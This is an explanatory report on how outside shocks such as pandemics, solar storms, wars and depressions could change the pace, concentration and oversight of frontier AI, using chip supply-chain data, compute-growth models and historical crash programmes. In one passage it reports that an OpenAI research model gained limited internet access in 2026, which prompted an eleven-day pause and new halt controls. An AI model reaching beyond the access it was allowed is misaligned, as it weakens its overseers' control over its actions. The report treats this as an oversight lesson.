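# How pandemics, solar storms and wars could change the pace and safety of frontier AI development

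## What frontier AI depends on and how an outside shock reaches it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few laboratories that build them, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their models write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training, testing and running AI models takes processing power, known as compute. Compute comes from specialised chips made in a handful of factories, and buying and powering these chips strains the finances of even the largest technology companies.

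An outside shock is a large disruption whose cause is not AI, such as a pandemic, a solar storm or a war fought for other reasons. It can still change how AI develops, because the factories, power stations and investors behind frontier AI also serve the rest of the economy, and the officials who oversee AI also handle other emergencies. The direction of the change is not obvious in advance, since a war might cut off a laboratory's chip supply but also persuade a defence ministry to fund a crash AI programme.

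### From factory to data centre

Nvidia designs the Blackwell, one of the leading AI chips, in California but does not manufacture it. Google, Amazon and AMD don't manufacture the rival processors they design either. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that chips are fabricated and packaged after they are designed. Other firms then build the chips into servers and mount the servers in racks.

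Fabrication takes place in a leading-edge fab, a factory that makes the most advanced logic chips. Nearly all AI chips are made in the fabs of one company, TSMC, most of them in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. The fabs use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. One such machine weighs 165 tons, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The fab produces a logic die, the part of the processor that does the arithmetic.

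Ordinary memory can't feed data to a logic die fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Most HBM comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the big chip designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025.

The memory makers ship their HBM to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins logic chips and memory into a finished AI processor. Packaging was the first serious bottleneck of the current boom, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. By the end of 2025, memory was probably the tightest constraint. That December, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry.

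The finished Blackwell is typically installed in a rack with 71 others, and the rack most likely goes to an American data centre. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain for its processors because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. That chain supplied roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

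AI chipmakers could more easily make up for a shortage of advanced logic than for a shortage of advanced packaging or HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic goes into phones, computers and other products. If a shock removed a tenth of the world's advanced logic, AI companies could probably outbid phone makers for a larger share of the rest, though fabs would need time to switch production over. If it removed a tenth of the packaging or HBM, AI companies would have very few other buyers to outbid, and AI chip output would fall by about a tenth.

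### Compute stock and compute flow

An outside shock affects the compute stock (the AI chips already installed) very differently from the compute flow (the new chips delivered in a given period).

AI chips vary widely in computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. The chip counts are estimates based on company accounts and press reports, and most of the error ranges span a factor of two. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, which can be some time before anyone switches them on.

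Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That product line alone added two million H100-equivalents that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

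The stock of AI compute has kept pace, with an estimated rough tripling during 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*). Its capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than its raw arithmetic, by 4.6-fold in one year compared with 2.6-fold, according to Li (2026), *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. This is because newer chips are also better at moving data in and out of memory and between one another.

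If the flow of new chips grows steadily at 2.5 times a year and no chip ever retires, the chips delivered in the past twelve months make up 60% of the whole stock (1 − 1/2.5), and those delivered in the past two years make up 84% (1 − 1/2.5²). In a normal year, the stock would grow to 2.5 times today's level. If deliveries stopped altogether for that year, the stock would not grow, but every existing data centre would keep running. If deliveries continued at today's rate, the stock would reach about 1.9 times today's level.

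A year without new chips would leave the laboratories with the machines they have now, most of which are recent. Those machines would stay useful for a while. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It is harder to say how much AI progress would slow, because laboratories also get more out of the same chips by improving their methods.

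### How a shock arrives

Trouble at a fab, a memory plant or a port reduces the supply of new chips but doesn't affect those already installed. The damage therefore takes time to appear, and it is greatest for developers that planned to grow fastest. There is little idle capacity to soften the shortage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes demand for AI output that appears to be growing much faster than supply. However, much of the world's existing compute is used outside the top laboratories, for image generation, biology, robotics and the systems that recommend videos and products. In a shortage, a rich laboratory could try to rent it.

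A power failure immediately affects the stock of installed chips. A single AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a countertop microwave, and the data centre around it roughly doubles that. All AI data centres together had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A growing share of this capacity is in very large single sites, the largest of which is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months. A regional blackout can therefore stop more compute than it could have a few years ago. Power also limits the flow of new chips, though more slowly, because they stay in the warehouse until somebody can connect them.

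Money is the third channel. At the leading AI companies that have published a breakdown of their spending, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of the total. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on course by mid-2026 to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. They have to borrow the difference or draw down savings. A war or an oil crisis that raised interest rates, or led Gulf investors to keep their money at home, could therefore reduce orders for chips without damaging any factories. The effect would be delayed because companies have already contracted for much of what they will receive over the next year or so.

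Illness, conscription, closed borders and cancelled visas can all keep researchers and engineers from their work. These absences may be becoming less of a problem for research, because coding agents don't get sick and are becoming more useful. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the agents OpenAI's own researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month. Absences matter more where a person still has to be present, as with the technicians who service lithography machines, the crews that replace electrical transformers, and the outside evaluators or inspectors who judge whether a model is safe.

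Government attention is the least mechanical of the five channels and perhaps the fastest. In an emergency, a government can commandeer chips, ration power, pay for a military AI programme or neglect an AI bill. US chip policy has changed quickly even in peacetime. The government imposed broad restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened them in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to a chip that Nvidia sold specifically for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Smugglers also evaded the controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the true figure could be less than half or more than double that.

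### Pace, concentration and oversight

A shock can affect three outcomes in AI development. One is pace, which is how quickly the most capable models improve. A chip shortage should slow it and a crash programme should speed it up, and the same event may cause both.

Concentration, the degree to which a few laboratories, cloud companies or states hold the compute for frontier AI, was already high and rising before any shock. Five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the compute they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five top developers by use instead of ownership. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose that year. A shortage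 could increase concentration further if the largest buyers hold long contracts and everyone else buys what is left. It could also reduce concentration if it stalled the leaders' expansion while smaller developers caught up using the chips they already had.

Oversight covers the checks on AI development both inside and outside the laboratories, including testing and review before release, outside evaluation, regulation and the power to halt development. In late 2026 the laboratories still control most of it. The leading laboratories publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will put in place before they train or release a model that has them. A newer tool is the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Outside evaluators also test some models, largely on terms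 agreed with the developers. These evaluators include the non-governmental organisations METR and Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute.

The law has also begun to impose safety requirements. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a chip shortage led laboratories to train equally capable models with less computation, thresholds of this kind could miss them.

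Real oversight takes time, as a recent pause at OpenAI shows. In September 2026 one of the company's research models gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

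An eleven-day halt is expensive in this industry. Anthropic's spending in the same quarter averaged about $110 million a day, so a company of that size that stopped everything for eleven days would spend about $1.2 billion on idle machines. OpenAI stopped only part of its work and could give the free machines other jobs, so its halt presumably cost much less. It may have worried more about losing its lead over competitors. An outside shock could raise or lower what a laboratory loses by halting. A laboratory that is short of compute, or that believes a hostile state is catching up, has more reason to skip the halt. One whose new data centre is waiting for a grid connection loses less by using the time for tests.

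### Earlier lists and forecasts

*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists nearly fifty events that could happen before advanced AI arrives and would matter for AI safety or policy. The list appeared at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo called it a speculative brainstorm and asked readers to keep their expectations low. Each entry is tagged by what it might affect: timelines (how long advanced AI takes to arrive), technical safety (how hard it is to make such AI safe and what research that needs), and policy (how easily the relevant actors can coordinate). There is also a general tag for chaos.

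Kokotajlo's list includes global catastrophe, with a pandemic and an exceptionally bad solar storm among the examples, as well as a large war, a global economic collapse and the sudden destruction of an important place such as a chip fab. All of these have the timelines tag, but none has the technical safety tag. This is a little odd, since Kokotajlo writes that a large war might put militarily useful research ahead of safety research. The technical safety tag probably concerns how hard the safety problem is, and a war doesn't make it harder, though it may well reduce the number of people working on it.

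Stephen Clare, who has written on great-power war for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that war between major states could do enormous damage directly, with nuclear weapons or newer ones. Rivalry can also be dangerous without any fighting, because it makes states less willing to cooperate on risky technologies and more inclined to race. In this case conflict is a risk factor, which means it raises the chance of a catastrophe without directly causing it. Most of the shocks that could reach AI laboratories are of interest because they are also risk factors.

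In 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that a given kind of event would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Their estimates were 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic and 0.2% for a solar storm. These figures can easily mislead as a guide to how likely shocks to AI development are, because they cover only events that directly kill that many people.

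Deaths are a poor measure of disruption to AI, and solar storms are the clearest example. The same forecasters put the chance of a storm larger than the 1859 Carrington event, the standard example of an extreme storm, at about 7% over the decade. They put the chance of a storm that kills a million people at 0.2%. They calculated this by multiplying their storm estimates by the chance that such a storm would be that deadly, which they could only place between 0.01% and 10%. The 7% figure is more relevant to a data centre operator, but it doesn't show what the storm would do to the grid.

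Death counts can understate or overstate a war's effect on AI development. One forecaster gave a conflict over Taiwan a 15% chance and assumed that only about 40% of such conflicts would kill a million people. The other 60% are excluded from the total, although a blockade with few casualties could stop the world's supply of AI chips. The war in Ukraine did not reach the threshold either. A genocide somewhat larger than Rwanda's, which killed about 800,000 people in a hundred days, would count in full but might not affect any chip factories. The pandemic figure has the same problem, since its historical base rate includes HIV/AIDS, which killed millions without closing any chip factories. Large regional conflict would be the most suitable category, but it appears only among the questions that the group might have forecast if it had had more energy.

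Another reason not to carry the 23% over is that the group's estimate for war is partly a forecast about AI. One forecaster gave superintelligent AI about a 40% chance of arriving within the decade, and put the chance of a war on this scale at perhaps 60% if it did, because of the instability it would bring, and perhaps 25% if it did not. A war caused by that instability would not be an outside shock.

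## How a shortage of chips becomes a delay in AI progress

To estimate how much a halt in chip deliveries would delay AI laboratories, we need a measure of AI progress and a rule that relates it to compute. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability finishes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour. METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

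Compute also grew exponentially over those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes a rule that links the two trends.

### From compute to time horizon

The model starts from effective compute. This is the arithmetic that goes into training a model, C, multiplied by a number A for the quality of the methods. Doubling A is as good as doubling C, because better methods get the same result from half the arithmetic. The time horizon Y is some function of the product:

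Y = F(A × C)

Better methods come from experiments. Researchers test their ideas by training many trial models, which takes experimental compute, E. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation for this from the economics of innovation:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more a laboratory learns by running more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The equation has no term for the researchers, which is the model's most debatable simplification.

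If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory that runs the same number of experiments every year improves its methods by a smaller percentage each time. To keep A growing steadily, it has to keep raising E, and the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. More compute therefore helps in two ways, by allowing a larger training run and more experiments to improve it.

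Whitfill and colleagues then add two observations, that time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, and assume that training and experimental compute grow in step. Under these conditions F has to be a power law, and the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. Their equation 7 turns this into a forecasting rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

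Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving the growth rate of something that quadruples every year leaves it doubling every year. For OpenAI, the two past rates were nearly equal between 2018 and 2025, so the ratio is close to one.

If the power law holds, models built with the same methods but different amounts of training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured some Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a shared slope explained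 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell a little below the line. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the biggest one with too little data. Correcting for that raised the R² to 0.949. The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and other mathematical models with constant returns to compute would pass the same test.

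Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend would suggest. The second delay is longer because agents can manage only shorter tasks at 80% reliability, so more doublings in task length remain when the slowdown begins. A chip shortage would likewise hardly delay a milestone that laboratories were about to reach, but it could delay a distant one by years. The delays are also longer if returns to compute diminish, as the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest. In that case, an agent that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

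The dates are already outdated. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of a later METR update, the time horizon has doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the earlier trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

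The change of trend conflicts with the model's assumption that both growth rates are steady. Horizon growth roughly doubled, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, only a little faster than before, so something other than the amount of compute must have helped. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures around the time laboratories introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Equation 7 does not account for a change of method on that scale.

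### A worked example

Suppose chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and a shock cuts them overnight to a tenth of their current level and keeps them there. When a stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, new chips arrive at an annual rate of 92% of the stock, since the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. A tenth of that rate would increase the stock by about 9% in the first year instead of 150%, if no chips are retired.

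This estimate uses equation 7, with past growth of 2.5-fold a year for compute and tenfold a year for the horizon, which is METR's newer figure. The logarithm of 1.09 is a little under a tenth of the logarithm of 2.5, so the horizon grows at a little under a tenth of its usual rate, or about 25% over the year. An agent that could handle eight-hour tasks at the start of the year could handle ten-hour tasks by the end, instead of eighty-hour ones.

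The laboratory needs a year to make the progress it used to make in five weeks, so it ends the year about eleven months behind. The delay hardly depends on which horizon trend is used. Under the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, the shortage would cut the year's rise from 3.3-fold to 12%, and the delay would again be eleven months. After two years the delay would be 22 months.

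However, Equation 7 understates progress in the first year. It gives the growth rate at which the model eventually settles, and Whitfill and colleagues point out that the model settles quickly only while compute is growing quickly. In this example compute has almost stopped growing, but the chips that ran last year's experiments can still run new ones. Under the model's equation for new ideas, these experiments still produce better methods, with gradually diminishing returns.

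Solving that equation directly gives a smaller delay. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that the paper cites, then for any λ between 0.5 and 1 the lab is about seven months behind after one year and 14 to 16 months behind after two.

The table applies equation 7 to some variations, so its delays are also on the high side.

| What happens during the year | Research compute at the end, relative to the start | Delay |
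|---|---|---|
| Chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold | 2.5 | none |
| Sales fall to a tenth | 1.09 | 11 months |
| Sales fall to a tenth, and laboratories move half of their customer-serving chips to research | 1.64 | 5½ months |
| Sales fall to a tenth, and a tenth of all chips fail each year | 1.00 | 12 months |

The row on moving chips assumes that a laboratory starts with half of its chips on research and half on serving customers. Moving all the customer chips to research would double its research compute, which is worth about nine months of ordinary growth. But the laboratory could do this only once, and it would then have no revenue to buy the few chips still for sale. A shortage could also lead a laboratory to do less research. If customers bid up the price of AI services, a laboratory that needs cash may move chips from research to serving them.

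If a tenth of all chips fail each year, the reduced deliveries are just enough to replace them. If a fifth fail, the stock shrinks by about 8% in the first year, and equation 7 predicts a shorter time horizon. That can't be right, because a trained model doesn't get worse when the chips that trained it break. Wear should be light at first anyway, because most of the stock is new.

How long the delay lasts depends on how chip sales recover. If sales return after a year to where they would have been without the shock, then after another year the stock of chips is only a little over three months behind. If sales instead resume at their level before the shock and grow at the old rate, the stock stays about a year behind permanently. A shock that idles factories but lets companies keep building new ones is therefore much less serious than one that also stops construction.

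### Is compute or labour the bottleneck?

These estimates use an equation for new ideas that doesn't include researchers. If clever people or AI agents can make up for missing experiments, a chip shortage delays progress less than the model implies.

Whitfill and colleagues test this in an appendix by adding human researchers to the equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because human staff grows slowly. It would be larger if AI agents counted as researchers, since their numbers and abilities can grow much faster.

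The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is above 1 for compute and labour, a laboratory with a fixed set of chips can keep making progress by adding researchers, but if it is below 1, the extra researchers soon have nothing to run their experiments on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if compute is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have bought a lot more of it per employee.

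Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But frontier models grew enormously in the years they studied, so a useful experiment needed more compute than before. When they measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

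Neither estimate is solid, because both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, and it changed it completely. That estimate is also sensitive to how one prices compute. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but one gives an elasticity of 0.89, which is just below 1 and so implies that compute and labor are complements rather than substitutes.

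The figures for research compute are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data series, so they assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over the decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

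Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own development if compute and human staff stopped growing, which is close to the situation in a long chip shortage. Better models help researchers find better methods, which in turn produce better models. This loop can sustain an acceleration only if each round helps research enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

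Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. They find that for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips to maintain its pace of progress, each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the laboratory would keep improving but gradually slow down. The calculation is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising lately.

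AI agents can't fully free a laboratory from a chip shortage, because they run on chips too. A laboratory would have to divide its fixed stock among agents that propose ideas, experiments that test them, and customers. A laboratory that couldn't enlarge its training runs would also miss some of the gains from methods that do little for a small run but save a great deal of compute in a large one. Davidson (2026) discusses these methods in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He accepts that they weaken the case for rapid progress on fixed compute, but guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

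### Evidence from 2026

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to it. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

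The chip figures show no sevenfold jump in February 2026. One reading is that AI agents have begun to find better methods faster than extra compute alone would allow. If so, a chip shortage would delay AI progress less than equation 7 predicts.

LessWrong user gw offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare compute. This fits the record fairly well, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If gw is right, the jump is weak evidence on whether labour can replace compute. But it does suggest that a laboratory can have a backlog of untried improvements,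 which it could draw on for a while in a shortage.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI's test sample is small. Pretraining loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two broader capability indices, one of them the ECI, show no matching bend. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to a Swedish news report (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

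According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

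There is a rival explanation here too. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause then was large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic may have started later.

If METR's guess is right, the compute model may not apply for much longer. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only until AI can drive its own improvement without more compute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers that it would rather keep than its entire human research staff. A chip shortage before a company reaches that point would probably delay it, but nobody has good data on how a later shortage would affect a laboratory whose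 researchers are software.

### The odds of derailment

The compute model estimates the length of a delay but not how likely a shock is. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) instead estimate the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They call such a system transformative AGI. They identify ten necessary steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these probabilities to get 0.4%.

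In the three steps about outside shocks, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 70% chance that war doesn't derail progress, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe economic depressions. Together these leave a 60% chance that none of them does. The shocks explain little of why the final estimate is so low, since it would still be only about 0.7% without them. Most of the pessimism is about software, hardware costs and robots. Much of it looks out of date after three years of rapid progress, but the estimates for shocks don't depend on it.

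The pandemic figure combines a 95% chance that natural pandemics cause no such delay with a 95% chance that engineered pandemics cause none. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a natural pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza at about 18% over twenty years, but they expect that many such outbreaks would either be met with fast countermeasures or cause too short a delay to matter.

For depressions, they count one technology-slowing event in about 200 years of American history, the Great Depression. American patent applications fell by more than 40% and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, although people kept inventing plenty in the 1930s. One event in 200 years gives a 10% chance over twenty years, which they halve to 5% because a depression might not delay AI or might come too late to do so. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event.

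Of these threats, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AI progress is least likely to escape disruption from war, mainly because of Taiwan. They argue that sanctions after a Chinese invasion would stop most AI chip production even if no wider war followed. They also think war becomes more likely as AGI approaches, because a country such as Russia might attack rather than let a rival's AI wipe out its power. That risk comes from AI itself, as does part of the risk in Samotsvety's war estimate.

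One reader objected that the war estimate relies too heavily on TSMC, since Nvidia had made leading chips at Samsung not long before and Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had assumed losing TSMC would delay AGI by a handful of years, not make it impossible. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity while Samsung worked out which existing contracts it could escape. Engineers would have to redesign the chips for Samsung's process and then fix the early manufacturing faults. Replacing TSMC's full volume would take new fabs, and investors might hesitate to pay for them while nobody knew how the conflict would end.

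The reply depends on the 2043 deadline as well as on TSMC. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that if transformative AGI comes by 2043, it will come near the end of the period, so a delay of a few years has about an even chance of pushing it past 2043. The reader accepted the point on that assumption. Someone who expects AGI much sooner should think the same delay is unlikely to push it past 2043.

If AGI arrives sooner, there is also less time for a shock to happen first, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to cut the derailment odds substantially. Their combined 40% chance of derailment over twenty years comes to about 2.5% a year if spread evenly, or 7% over three years. Spreading it evenly is crude, because the risk of a war over Taiwan depends on political and military decisions that could be concentrated in a few of those years.

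## Crash research programmes: wartime science, the atomic bomb and Covid vaccines

A shock can also speed up research. In an emergency, a government may be willing to spend almost any amount of money to solve a technical problem, and may remove whatever normally slows the work, sometimes including safety checks. The usual precedents are the research office that the United States set up for the Second World War, the atomic bomb project that grew out of it, and the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. All three were fast, but their safety records are very different.

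### The wartime research office

In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page plan for a committee that would put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and a year later he expanded the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD worked.

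The OSRD paid universities and companies to do its research, which was a radical step when the federal government funded very little outside research except in agriculture. For weapons research, civilian specialists drew up projects with military officers, a committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve urgent projects immediately. Contractors usually started work after receiving a letter of intent, weeks or months before they had a contract. MIT's radar laboratory began in November 1940 with about 20 scientists and eventually employed nearly 4,000 people.

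Contracts stated the problem in general terms and left the method to the researchers. They typically ran for about six months, on the understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well. Several companies refused to sign at first because the early contracts let the government decide who would own any inventions. The office gave way and let most companies keep their patents, but took a free licence for military use.

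Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $167.5 million in the fifth. It totalled $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, far more than the federal government had previously spent on research.

The office chose contractors for speed and quality, and gave much less weight to cost or to distributing the money widely. MIT and Caltech together received about 40% of the money, and ten states received about 90%. Critics of this approach, notably Senator Harley Kilgore, complained at the time that much of the country's scientific talent was sitting idle, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021).

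The concentration outlasted the war. Gross and Sampat collected the records of all OSRD contracts and compared the technologies and places that the office had backed with those it had not, before and after the war. Patenting surged in the favoured fields and places. The effect lasted through the 1970s, according to *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that employment grew too. The areas around Boston and Silicon Valley were among the places that benefited.

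It is hard to tell how much of this the OSRD caused, because the office deliberately picked the strongest institutions and the most promising fields, and some of them would have pulled ahead anyway. Comparing each place with its own past helps, but it can't rule out that microwave engineering in Boston, for example, was about to grow quickly in 1940 even without the war.

NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) summarises a study in which Gross and Sampat matched all 590 contracts of the OSRD's medical committee to scientific publications from 1930 to 1970. They split the subjects the committee supported by how much scientists had published on them before the war. In subjects with few prewar publications, output was nearly 100% above its 1930 level by the early 1950s and still about 60% above it in 1970. In more established subjects, the increase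 peaked at about 40% in 1946 and then mostly faded. Crash programmes therefore seem to have the largest lasting effect on young fields. The types of drug the committee had concentrated on also yielded one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other types did.

The work that scientists put aside is harder to count. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's closest colleagues at the OSRD, wrote that the war had mostly suspended advances in pure science. By October 1941 the office's projects already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Medical researchers turned from peacetime diseases to military ones. Bush ranked advanced rocketry below the atomic bomb because he expected rockets to matter only in a later war. The Patent Office stopped examining inventions whose disclosure it considered a security risk.

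As a result, the programme relied largely on earlier discoveries. Its malaria researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and found chloroquine, which transformed treatment after the war but came too late for the soldiers, who took atabrine, a drug already on sale before the war. Bush's report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation; NSF, 2023), credits the wartime advances in medicine to a "large backlog of scientific data" from basic research. If a government mobilised AI laboratories today, research with no quick practical use would again be the easiest to postpone, including much of the work on understanding what goes on inside AI models.

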